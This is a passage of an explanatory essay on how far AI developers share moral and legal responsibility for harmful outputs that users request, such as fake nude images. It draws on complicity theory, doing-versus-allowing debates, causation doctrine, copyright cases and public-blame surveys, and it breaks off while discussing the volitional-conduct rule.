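# How Responsible Is an AI Developer for Harmful Output That a User Asked For?

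## What are the degrees of responsibility, and who is in the chain?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and computer code on request, and some people request harmful things, such as instructions for a weapon or a fake nude picture of someone they know. If the model produces the output and someone is harmed, the user has clearly done wrong, but it is much less clear how much responsibility the company that built the model also bears. This question drew wide attention in early 2026, when users had xAI's chatbot Grok undress real people in photographs.

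Philosophers and courts mostly treat responsibility for another person's wrong as a matter of degree. They worked out the degrees on older and simpler cases, such as a shop with a photocopier or a carrier that delivers a parcel. Much of the current dispute is about which of those cases a generative model resembles. Unwanted errors, such as a false accusation that a chatbot invents about a stranger, raise a different problem because the user hasn't asked for anything wrong.

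### From request to harm

For example, a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to an online image editor and asks it to remove the colleague's clothes, an alteration usually called nudification. The editor returns a realistic nude, and the user posts it in a work chat group.

The chain starts well before the upload, with the *developer*, the company that trains a model and sets what it will and will not do. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of American copyright law, divides the making of generative AI into eight stages. People create works, and others turn the works into data and compile the data into training sets. A developer trains a model on those sets and may tune it further. A company then deploys the model, users generate outputs with it, and staff keep adjusting it by rating prompts and results, a step that engineers call alignment. At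 each stage somebody makes a choice that can matter in court. For the nude picture, the early choices include whether to train on nude images and whether to train the model to refuse requests like this one.

Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority, with a small set of hard rules that nobody lower in the ranking can override. One of these rules prohibits helping a user make a bomb. A company that has announced which requests its model should refuse can hardly argue that the user alone is responsible for how the model responds. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior may fall short of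 the document.

A *deployer* offers the model to users. This is often the developer, but sometimes another company builds the model into its own product, as a bank might with a customer-service chatbot. Terms for these parties vary. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, uses "creators", "operators" and "integrators". Anthropic uses "operators" for the businesses that build on its models, while OpenAI calls such businesses "developers". A deployer can give the model a *system prompt*, meaning standing instructions that precede the user's request, and can often see what users ask for. Lee and colleagues point out that whoever hosts the service can also screen prompts for telltale words, retrain the model, reject finished images that fail a check, or shut the service down. A *safeguard* is a measure, such as refusal training or a filter,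 that stops a model from producing harmful output.

The next people in the chain are the user, who asks for the picture, and the person who uses it against the victim. In the example these are the same person, but someone else who found the picture in the chat could use it for blackmail. The victim is outside the chain. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. The colleague in the photograph is a third party who agreed to no terms of service and may never have heard of the editor.

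When many parties contribute to a harm, criminal law may hold only the person closest to it responsible. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the car company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. When a user requests harmful output, the closest person is the user. Just Security notes that an AI system's help does not reduce the user's guilt, just as a human accomplice's help would not. But the user's full guilt leaves open whether the company is also guilty, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

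### Four degrees

*Permitting* means offering a general product and failing to stop a kind of misuse one could have stopped. For example, a copy shop provides coin-operated photocopiers, and a customer copies an entire textbook while the clerk isn't watching.

A company is *facilitating* misuse when it knows about the misuse and keeps supplying help that makes it easier. In 2014 federal prosecutors accused the courier FedEx of roughly this. According to Just Security's account of the indictment, online pharmacies were selling controlled drugs based on a web questionnaire, and FedEx kept shipping the parcels after officials had warned it several times. FedEx pleaded not guilty and the government dropped the charges four days into the trial, so the case illustrates facilitation but doesn't establish that FedEx did it.

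*Inducing* means encouraging the misuse through promotion, instruction or reward. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, coached advertisers to reword prostitution ads so they would pass the site's moderation. Two company officers pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and three others were convicted at trial.

*Designing for misuse* is at the far end, and means building or tailoring a product so that the misuse is one of its purposes. Lee and colleagues mention a distributor who sold fast duplicating machines along with blank cassettes cut to the exact length of Michael Jackson's. Blank cassettes of standard length have many uses, but the only realistic use for one cut to match a particular album is copying that album.

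Four imaginary companies receive the colleague's photograph with the same request. On the definitions above, Company A permits misuse because its filters against nudification miss the request. Company B facilitates misuse because it knows that it receives many such requests and changes nothing. Company C induces misuse by advertising that its editor refuses nothing. Company D designs for misuse by training and selling a mode for undressing people in photographs.

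Some cases don't fit neatly under one label. C's slogan doesn't mention nudity, so whether it encourages this misuse specifically is debatable. Backpage's managers did more than coach, since they also shaped the business around the ads. The ladder also doesn't track the amount of harm. If A has a hundred million customers and D a few thousand, A's leaky filter may let through more fake nudes than D's whole product generates.

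### Where a generative model strains the ladder

Many of the older cases concern companies that carried content someone else had made. The New York Court of Appeals' *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974) is a very clear example. Donald Jackson had leased telephone equipment that played callers a recording accusing a bishop, Leroy Anderson, of fathering children by women and girls in the church. Anderson complained to the telephone company. A manager listened to the message and offered to try to get Jackson to stop, but the recordings continued and Jackson added new accusations. By then the company was facilitating, in the sense above, but the court still ruled in its favor.

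Judge Gabrielli, concurring, reasoned that the company played no direct part in spreading the libel. He argued that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel that someone typed on a leased IBM typewriter, or Xerox for one that someone copied on a leased copier, even if the manufacturer had notice. He distinguished telegraph companies because their employees took an active part in sending the message.

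A model that fulfills a request contributes much more to the content than the telegraph clerk did. Jackson wrote his accusations himself, whereas the user of the image editor supplies a photograph and a short sentence, and the model generates the body in the finished picture. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that when a model's output resembles a copyrighted work, most of the information in that output came from the model and little from the prompt.

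Permitting and facilitating are hard to tell apart here because the company that fails to stop the request also fulfills it. If a telephone company fails to cut off a caller, the caller still does the rest, but if Company A's filter misses a request, A's own computers draw the whole picture. The only remaining difference between A and B is what each company knows, and even that is hard to establish, since A may hold logs of every request that no employee has read.

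Developers can reply that a photocopier also produces a finished product, yet courts treat the customer who runs the machine as the copier. A shop counts as the copier only when it makes the copies for the customer. The image editor's user likewise picks the photograph, types the request and starts an automatic process, and the ability to draw a nude is also used to draw a swimsuit for a clothing catalog. Just Security argues along these lines that the many legitimate uses of generative models make it hard to show that a developer meant them for crime. This is a good answer to the charge that the company wanted the picture, but a weaker one to the charge that the company made it.

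The same guide describes the unpredictability of these systems as a possible defense for their makers, but that argument fits accidents better than requests, because an image that matches the user's prompt is not a surprise. Gabrielli also relied partly on the telephone company's status as a public utility, which had to serve everyone and could cut off a line only on listed grounds. The owner of an image editor has no such duty and can refuse nudification requests from everyone.

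### What the company knew and wanted

Because responsibility depends so much on knowledge, the law's scale of mental states is useful here. Justice Kagan briefly summarizes it in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a United States Supreme Court case about sentencing for violent felonies, in an opinion that three other justices joined. Her summary draws on the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures.

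A person acts with *purpose* when they consciously desire a result, and with *knowledge* when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. *Recklessness* is consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Speeding through a crowded area can qualify even when the odds of hitting anyone are well below half. *Negligence* is failing to notice such a risk when one should have. These are criminal definitions. Civil courts use the same words, but civil negligence usually means an ordinary lack of reasonable care and does not have to be gross.

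Company D clearly acts with purpose, and B acts with knowledge. C is harder to classify, because its managers may want only customers and be indifferent to what the customers do. A court would have to infer purpose from the advertising. A's degree of responsibility depends on facts that outsiders can't see. If nobody at A thought to test the wording that slipped through, A was at most negligent. If a tester reported the problem and managers released the editor anyway, A was arguably reckless. But recklessness is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and left it in place to save money, and the jury acquitted.

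An executive at A who avoids reading its logs because they suspect what is in them gains little protection. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

Scale causes a deeper difficulty, because these definitions suit a person who does one thing once, like the speeding driver, who will probably hit nobody on any given trip. Suppose that A receives a million nudification requests a year and its filters stop 99.9 percent of them, so that a thousand pictures still get through. A's managers can be practically certain that there will be victims, though they cannot name one. Read literally, the code's definition would count that as knowledge and put A in the same category as B merely because A had grown. Courts have resisted this step, at least in copyright, where Lee and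 colleagues found that they distinguish a general awareness that some users will infringe from specific knowledge of a particular infringement.

### Whose wrong, and whose blame

*Direct liability*, which criminal lawyers often call primary liability, is legal responsibility for one's own wrongful act. *Secondary liability* is responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, and it generally requires a more culpable state of mind. Just Security explains that to prove someone aided and abetted a crime, prosecutors must usually show that the person took an affirmative act with the purpose of making the crime succeed.

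Direct liability can require much less. In copyright, it requires neither intent nor knowledge. A court held George Harrison liable for taking the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that he had done so subconsciously. So it can matter a great deal whether a court treats the nude picture as the company's act or the user's. If it is the company's, carelessness may be enough, depending on the law in question. If it is the user's, the claimant has to connect the company to the user's wrongdoing.

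Copyright law now has a fairly clear rule for the secondary route. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a suit by music companies against an internet provider whose customers had infringed their copyrights. As the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reported, the Court held that a company is not liable merely for serving the general public while knowing that some people will use the service to infringe. The company must have induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Applied to the image editors, that rule would make D liable, and also C if its slogan counts as inducement, but not A or B. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a summary of the ruling, gives the substantial lawful uses of internet access as a reason for the result. Image editors also have many lawful uses, but the rule may not apply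 to them because an internet provider, like a telephone company, only carries what others send.

Someone can be legally liable with little moral blame, or morally to blame without being liable. Harrison was liable but hardly to blame. Company B may be to blame without being liable for its inaction. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is a crime only if a statute makes it one or the law imposes a duty to act, so if no law requires B to do anything about the requests it knows of, its inaction may be shameful but lawful. However, the code's rule covers only omissions "unaccompanied by action", and B is still acting, because it keeps running the system that generates the pictures.

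## How do moral philosophers grade helping someone else do wrong?

Company B may break no law by running an editor that it knows produces fake nudes, but moral philosophers can still ask how much blame it deserves. They have several systems for judging this. The systems agree about company D, which sells a mode for undressing people, but differ considerably about B, which knows about the misuse without wanting it.

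### From silence to joint wrongdoing

Philosophers call someone who contributes to another person's wrong *complicit*. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, grades complicity in detail. According to Hugo Slim's review, the book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora, after a medical talk, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and Lepora and Goodin ask whether that answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

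The mildest cases in Lepora and Goodin's range involve people who have some connection to a wrong but do nothing to cause it. They may *connive* at it (tacitly assent to it) or *condone* it (forgive it). An engineer at a rival firm who notices B's fake nudes and keeps quiet is conniving. But if criminals commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them, the witness's silence has helped to cause it.

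Complicit contributors come next. Their acts help to cause the wrong but are not part of it. Co-principals, at the far end, adopt the plan as their own and carry out some of it, like the getaway driver in a bank robbery. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, adds two examples from technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others later do with it. Consultants are co-principals if they customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people.

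Companies A, B and C are at least contributors, since their computers produce the pictures. D is much closer to the consultants. The consultants know their client and its purpose, while D has never heard of the colleague in the photograph. But D planned this kind of wrong in advance and does most of the work each time a customer commits it.

### What the blame depends on

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. A person must contribute voluntarily, and must know both that they are contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. They don't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. Ignorance is no excuse if it is the person's own fault. Someone who meets the threshold only has what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer", and may have a good answer.

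How much blame follows depends on four things. One is the badness of the wrong itself. Another is the contributor's responsibility, which combines how freely they acted with how much they knew. The size of the contribution covers how necessary it was, how close it came to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether anyone could have reversed it. The last factor is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin combine the four in a formula:

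blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake nude scores 0.5 for badness and each company's contribution scores 0.8. B knows what is happening and acts freely, so its responsibility is 1. With no shared purpose, its blame is 0.4. A's filter missed a wording that its testers perhaps ought to have tried, so its responsibility might be 0.2 and its blame 0.08. D's blame also starts at 0.4, and a shared purpose score of 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. C's blame falls between B's and D's, depending on what its managers want.

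Nobody can measure these quantities, and Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky", but its structure has useful implications. Because responsibility multiplies everything else, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame, though the teller contributes a great deal. B can be to blame even with a shared purpose of zero. A's blame depends almost entirely on what it knew or should have known, which is a reason to care how thoroughly a developer tests its product.

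### Doing, allowing and enabling

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews several ways to distinguish the two. On Philippa Foot's account, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped. A person merely allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by *enabling* harm, which means removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence.

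Other philosophers treat enabling as a separate category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that morality requires people to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland used empirical studies to argue that people treat removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing harm.

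Suppose that C once had a filter and removed it to advertise that its editor refuses nothing. This sounds like enabling. On Jeff McMahan's account, however, removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if the barrier either needed continuing effort or was not yet in operation. C could argue that its filter meets these conditions because C built and maintained it.

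A case involving a gallows shows a weakness in the argument. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. Pulling the lever removes his support, but Samuel Rickless counts it as starting a harmful sequence, because nothing was threatening the man beforehand. The colleague in the photograph is in a similar position. The user's wish alone does nothing to a photograph, though one could say it was already a threat.

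Warren Quinn's train case is more useful for B. You are on a train, hurrying to save drowning people, when you see a person tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks that you kill the person on the track, even though you haven't moved, because the train is acting as your agent. If you had left the train running for some unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

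B's editor is also a machine that B could stop. If B lets the editor keep fulfilling nudification requests because B wants the income from them, by Quinn's reasoning B does the harm. If B just doesn't want to spend engineers' time on a filter and would be happy for someone else to block the requests, B allows the harm. A also allows harm, since A was trying to stop such requests. C and D want their editors to fulfill whatever users ask, so they do harm. These verdicts are tentative. Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

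Allowing harm isn't always judged more leniently than doing it, either. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Most people struggle to see a moral difference. Quinn replies that the distinction between doing and allowing determines how much it takes to justify an act, while blame for an unjustified act depends much more on motive and expected harm. A manager at A would resemble Jones if they noticed a gap in the filter and left it open in the hope that users would find it.

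### Wanting the harm and merely expecting it

The doctrine of double effect concerns harm that someone expects but does not intend. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the other bombs a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the second pilot may act permissibly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend only the good effect. The harm must not be the means of producing the good. There must be a proportionately serious reason for accepting the harm. Michael Walzer defended a further condition for war, that the person must try to minimize the harm, even if this means accepting some loss or risk themselves.

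Not intending a harm is therefore only part of a defense. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones is still to blame, even if they meant only to relieve the pain. Similarly, B doesn't intend the fake nudes, and general photo editing is a good thing to offer, but B foresees the harm and has done nothing to reduce it. A has tried to reduce it, and passes if its precautions were reasonable.

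D might claim to pass too, because it intends only to sell pictures and regrets any humiliation that follows. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to what a person intends that calling them side effects seems absurd. Quinn proposes asking instead whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through that involvement. D does, because its undressing mode earns money only by using photographs of the people it wrongs.

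However, experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who is angry with B may therefore feel sure that B wanted the pictures when the evidence shows only that B tolerated them.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians apply similar reasoning to helpers. According to F. E. Klueg's encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in*, *formal* cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, and it is always wrong. *Material* cooperation means helping without sharing that purpose, and a sufficiently serious reason can justify it. A shopkeeper cooperates materially by selling whiskey to a customer who then gets drunk, because whiskey has other uses.

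A helper can also cooperate formally without admitting to any bad purpose. Someone who fetches a ladder for a burglar and sets it up at the house cannot reasonably deny sharing the burglar's aim, because in those circumstances the help has no other purpose. D's undressing mode is like the ladder. C's slogan is more ambiguous, because people might want an unrestricted editor for art or satire. A and B are more like the whiskey seller.

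Klueg also grades cooperation by closeness. An anesthetist at a wrongful operation is closer to the wrong than the nurse who prepared the instruments, and so needs a stronger justification. Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, goes further and argues that a helper may not perform any part of the wrongful act, even out of fear.

If the wrong is posting the fake nude in the chat group, B only supplied the means. But if making the picture already wrongs the colleague, B's computers carried out part of the wrong, and on Oderberg's view no benefit could justify B's decision to go on fulfilling such requests. The verdict on B therefore depends partly on who counts as having made the picture, which is also a legal question.

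Oderberg adds the condition that the helper's benefit must not come from the wrongdoing. He imagines that Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to be used in people-trafficking, and that Vincent promises to pay back double out of the proceeds. Handing over money is normally innocent and Tom disapproves of trafficking, but he is still using the trafficking to enrich himself. B should therefore find out who its paying customers are. If many of them subscribe to undress people they know, B is profiting from the wrong much as Tom does.

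### The hard case of company B

| Company | Lepora and Goodin | Doing or allowing | Double effect | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: filter misses the request | Little blame, depending on its testing | Allows | Passes if it took reasonable care | Material |
| B: knows and changes nothing | Complicit without sharing the purpose | Does harm if it wants the income, otherwise allows | Fails to minimize the harm | Material, but perhaps too close to justify |
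| C: advertises no refusals | Complicit, and more so if it wants this misuse | Does harm | Fails if it relies on misuse to attract customers | Formal if the slogan clearly invites misuse |
| D: sells an undressing mode | Close to a joint wrongdoer | Does harm | Fails, because the harm is part of the plan | Formal |

Every column gives some ground for criticizing B, but each criticism would require B to do something different. Suppose B installs the best available filter and a few requests still get through. Under double effect, B could now be entirely blameless. Lepora and Goodin would still say that B knowingly contributes to those pictures and must justify doing so, although it now has a good justification.

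Christopher Kutz, another philosopher of complicity, places much more weight on intention. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates his central principle with the firebombing of Dresden. An airman on the raid may have had no effect on the number of people killed, but he intentionally took part in what the group did. Kutz therefore holds the airman accountable for what the group did together, "independently of the actual difference" he made.

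Kutz's principle applies fairly easily to D, because D and its customers are both trying to produce the same undressed picture. It doesn't seem to apply to B. The user wants the picture and B wants subscribers, so they share no project that B could intentionally take part in.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates taking part in something with contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A country can lend warships to another without joining its war. Lepora and Goodin think knowingly contributing from outside is enough for complicity, and that joining in or sharing the purpose makes it worse.

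Lepora and Goodin have the stronger position on B. A company that knowingly supplies a thousand fake nudes surely owes an explanation, whatever it hoped to gain.

Kutz's account works better in cases where no individual makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who openly collects donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than the job costs. No single donation was necessary, so it is hard to explain why any donor is to blame if blame depends on causing the murder. The same problem arises inside D if two hundred engineers build the undressing mode and any one of them could have resigned without delaying it. Lawson (2013) takes a middle position: people are to blame for a collective harm insofar as they knowingly participate in it. That would cover an engineer who dislikes the product but keeps building it.

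### "They would have got it elsewhere"

B might reply that the user would have gone to another site. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of two Gestapo officers is a strong objection to this. Franz tortures someone to death, and if he had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder argues that Hans's availability does not reduce Franz's wrongdoing.

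Yet the theologians do give weight to whether the wrongdoer could get the help elsewhere. Klueg writes that help is easier to justify when it is readily available from others. Oderberg compares two people who each give a fraudster a password. He thinks the one who is the only possible source needs a better reason than the one whose password the fraudster could easily find elsewhere.

These views are compatible, because Franz commits the wrong himself and the password holder only supplies a means. The defense is therefore weakest if producing the picture is itself the wrong. Even a supplier's contribution is only reduced by the defense, not eliminated. Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some possible course of events, as with a backup assassin who turns out not to be needed. The defense also does little to excuse D, since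 the shared-purpose part of their formula doesn't depend on the size of the contribution.

The claim that users would get the pictures elsewhere is also not true of everyone, since some would give up if they had to find a disreputable site, pay for it or install software. Suppose that B fulfills a thousand nudification requests and that seven hundred of the users would have succeeded elsewhere. The other three hundred got their pictures only because B helped. And if every site can excuse itself by pointing to the others, no one is held responsible for any of the pictures.

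### Benefits on the other side

A developer can also argue that its product does far more good than harm. Lepora and Goodin take this kind of argument seriously because they hold that complicity is always wrong to some extent but can still be the right choice overall. They apply this view to aid organizations in the Rwandan refugee camps, which *génocidaires* controlled. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

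The argument works only if the good can't be done without the harm. An aid agency may have no way of feeding refugees without also helping the men who run the camp. B can refuse to undress people in photographs and still edit holiday pictures, so the editor's overall value doesn't justify this one use. A has a better case, because catching the last few harmful requests might mean blocking many medical or artistic images, and A could reasonably decide that users would lose too much.

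Someone who is justified in contributing to a wrong still has obligations. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's account to fertility doctors whose clinics promote unproven treatments. It argues that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing their part in it, or openly explaining why they continue. For A, that could mean publishing its filter's failure rate and helping victims get pictures removed.

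Some critics will find this too permissive. Slim expects objections that the approach is too concerned with consequences, and for Klueg no benefit could excuse D, because formal cooperation is always wrong. Quinn's defense of rights supports a similar objection. He argues that a person's body isn't really their own if others may use it whenever they would gain more than the person loses. Although a photograph is not a body, the colleague could fairly make a similar complaint about an editor that benefits only other people.

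### A developer's own grading

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes this kind of grading. It directs Claude to hold acts nobody requested to a higher standard than acts it was instructed to take, and direct harm to a higher standard than harm that occurs through a third party's free choice. Claude should also weigh how likely and severe the harm is, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Several of these considerations correspond to Lepora and Goodin's badness and contribution factors.

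The fake nude shows how the two distinctions can lead to different judgments. The user asked for the picture, which lowers the standard. But if the picture wrongs the colleague as soon as it exists, the harm is direct, and the user's later decision to post it only adds to that harm.

The allowance for instructed acts also applies to the model, but it does not carry over neatly to the company, because no user instructs Anthropic to release a model that complies. The constitution partly addresses this by having Claude treat its answers as policies. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would cause harm, while others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. A question about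 which household chemicals are dangerous to mix comes mostly from people who want to avoid an accident. A request to alter a colleague's photograph so that they appear naked has very few innocent senders, so refusing it does almost no harm.

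## Is the output the user's act or the developer's?

The rules about helpers are fairly lenient, but they protect a company like B only if the fake nude is the user's own act. It could be described as either the user's act or B's, because the user typed the request and B's model drew the body.

### The user's choice and the causal chain

The classic argument for calling the output the user's act comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they observed that courts trace a harm back through its causes much as other people do, and usually stop at a free, informed and deliberate act by someone who meant to bring the harm about, treating anything earlier as background. If a customer buys a kitchen knife and fatally stabs someone, the stabbing caused the death and the sale only made it possible. Lawyers call the stabbing an *intervening act*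 that breaks the causal chain.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this idea in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. Kennedy was still criminally responsible for supplying the heroin.

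By the same reasoning, an adult who knows what nudification is and asks for it without pressure breaks the causal chain between the editor and the harm. But this reasoning covers only harm the user chose. Someone who asks for a summer outfit and receives a nude hasn't chosen the nudity. Hart and Honoré also treated persuasion separately, since a person who talks someone into a crime shares responsibility for it however freely the other person acts. Company C might fall under that exception because of its slogan about refusing nothing.

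The argument also fails when the earlier person's duty was to prevent the later act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewelry. The thief acted freely, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré accepted this kind of liability, which they described as liability for giving someone an opportunity to do harm, as distinct from causing the harm.

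So we can't say whether the user's choice excuses a developer until we know whether the developer had a duty to stop the user. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The decorator had one because the client trusted him with the house, but the colleague in the photograph has entrusted nothing to B. Still, B can easily refuse the request, nobody else can refuse it, and the colleague doesn't know what is happening. Those facts make a fairly strong moral case for a duty, whatever the law in a particular country.

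Timing is a further problem for B's argument. The knife seller and Kennedy had finished acting before the other person made a choice. With a hosted model, the user chooses first and the company's computers make the picture afterwards. B could reply that it finished acting when it released the editor, and that everything since then has been automatic, but Quinn's train passenger could make the same excuse about the train. B's argument is much better for the later step of posting the picture in the chat group, because there the user's choice does come last.

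### Full responsibility for more than one party

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, gives good reasons to think that the user's full responsibility for the picture would not by itself make the company less responsible. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible and it is hard to deal with them all. Other philosophers had worried about "responsibility gaps", harms from AI for which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control or foresight.

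Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean *answerability*, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to the people harmed. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

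Kiener then describes a case with two wrongdoers. Two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. Neither is solely responsible for the death, but each is fully responsible, because the presence of a second wrongdoer does not excuse the first. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie".

A fake nude is more like the case where both bullets are needed to kill, because the picture requires both the request and the model. Kiener accepts that in this case a person's degree of responsibility may depend on how much they contributed. Whether each assassin is more or less responsible than before depends on what causation means. If it means transferring energy, each contributes less, because one bullet is no longer enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the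 victim would have survived if either had not fired. Either way, each assassin partly caused the whole death, rather than causing part of it, and must answer for all of it.

The account also helps answer the excuse that the user would have got the picture elsewhere. Kiener holds that a backup who would have caused the harm but never had to act is not answerable for it. So in this instance B is answerable and the rival site that would have drawn the picture is not.

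These conclusions are modest. Kiener's AI examples are accidents with self-driving vehicles, where nobody wanted the harm, and answerability is much weaker than blame. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might owe the victim only an explanation. The account also assumes an obligation to guard against the harm, which a developer could dispute. Still, a developer can't clear itself just by showing that the user acted very wrongly.

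### Whom do people blame?

Researchers have some evidence about how the public divides blame, although they collected most of it while studying other harms. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment that Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Their final sample was 1,802 people, nationally representative by age and gender.

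Each participant read one story about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin used a standard language model, a model further trained on Robin's own writing, or no model. The post was either useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

When Robin used a standard model instead of writing unaided, credit for the useful post fell by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) Blame for the harmful post did not change significantly in the United States or China, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more for using the model. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of the lost credit in the United States and Britain, but less than half of it in China, where the gain was not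 statistically significant. The training made little difference to blame, except perhaps in China. One American participant wrote that if you publish something under your name, "it's your responsibility".

This fits the idea that a machine's contribution doesn't reduce the user's blame. But Robin was only careless and never asked for disinformation, so the experiment doesn't directly measure blame for requested harm. A user who wanted the disinformation would presumably get at least as much blame as Robin did. Participants also didn't rate the company that made the model, so those who gave Robin 90 points might have given the developer 90 as well, or none.

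In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States without a background in computing, recruited between January and May 2026. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. In the survey, participants read short scenarios and ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3).

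On average, people ranked the user first (an average rank of roughly 1.8), the developer or deployer second (about 2.0), and the system last (about 2.2). Random ranking would have given each an average of 2.0, so the preference is weak. Strong preferences may also have differed between scenarios and cancelled out in the averages. Reading alarming articles about AI barely changed how people ranked the user and the developer.

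Only one of the twelve scenarios, a deliberate disinformation campaign, clearly describes a serious harm that the user wanted. In another, someone generates a fake headline as a joke. Most of the rest involve mistakes, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. The averages pool the scenarios, so they don't show how people judged the disinformation campaign. The ranking also allowed no ties, so participants couldn't answer that the user and the developer were both fully responsible. Kiener raises exactly that possibility. A better survey would describe a harmful request that the model fulfilled and ask for a separate blame score for each party.

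### Who makes the copy?

American copyright law has a rule for machines that copy on request. It began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which an internet provider's computers had automatically copied a subscriber's infringing posts. A federal court in California ruled that the provider was not a direct infringer, because direct liability requires "some element of volition or causation". Lawyers now call this the *volitional-conduct* requirement. The defendant must have done the copying, not just owned a system that someone else used to do it. The defendant need not have wanted to infringe.

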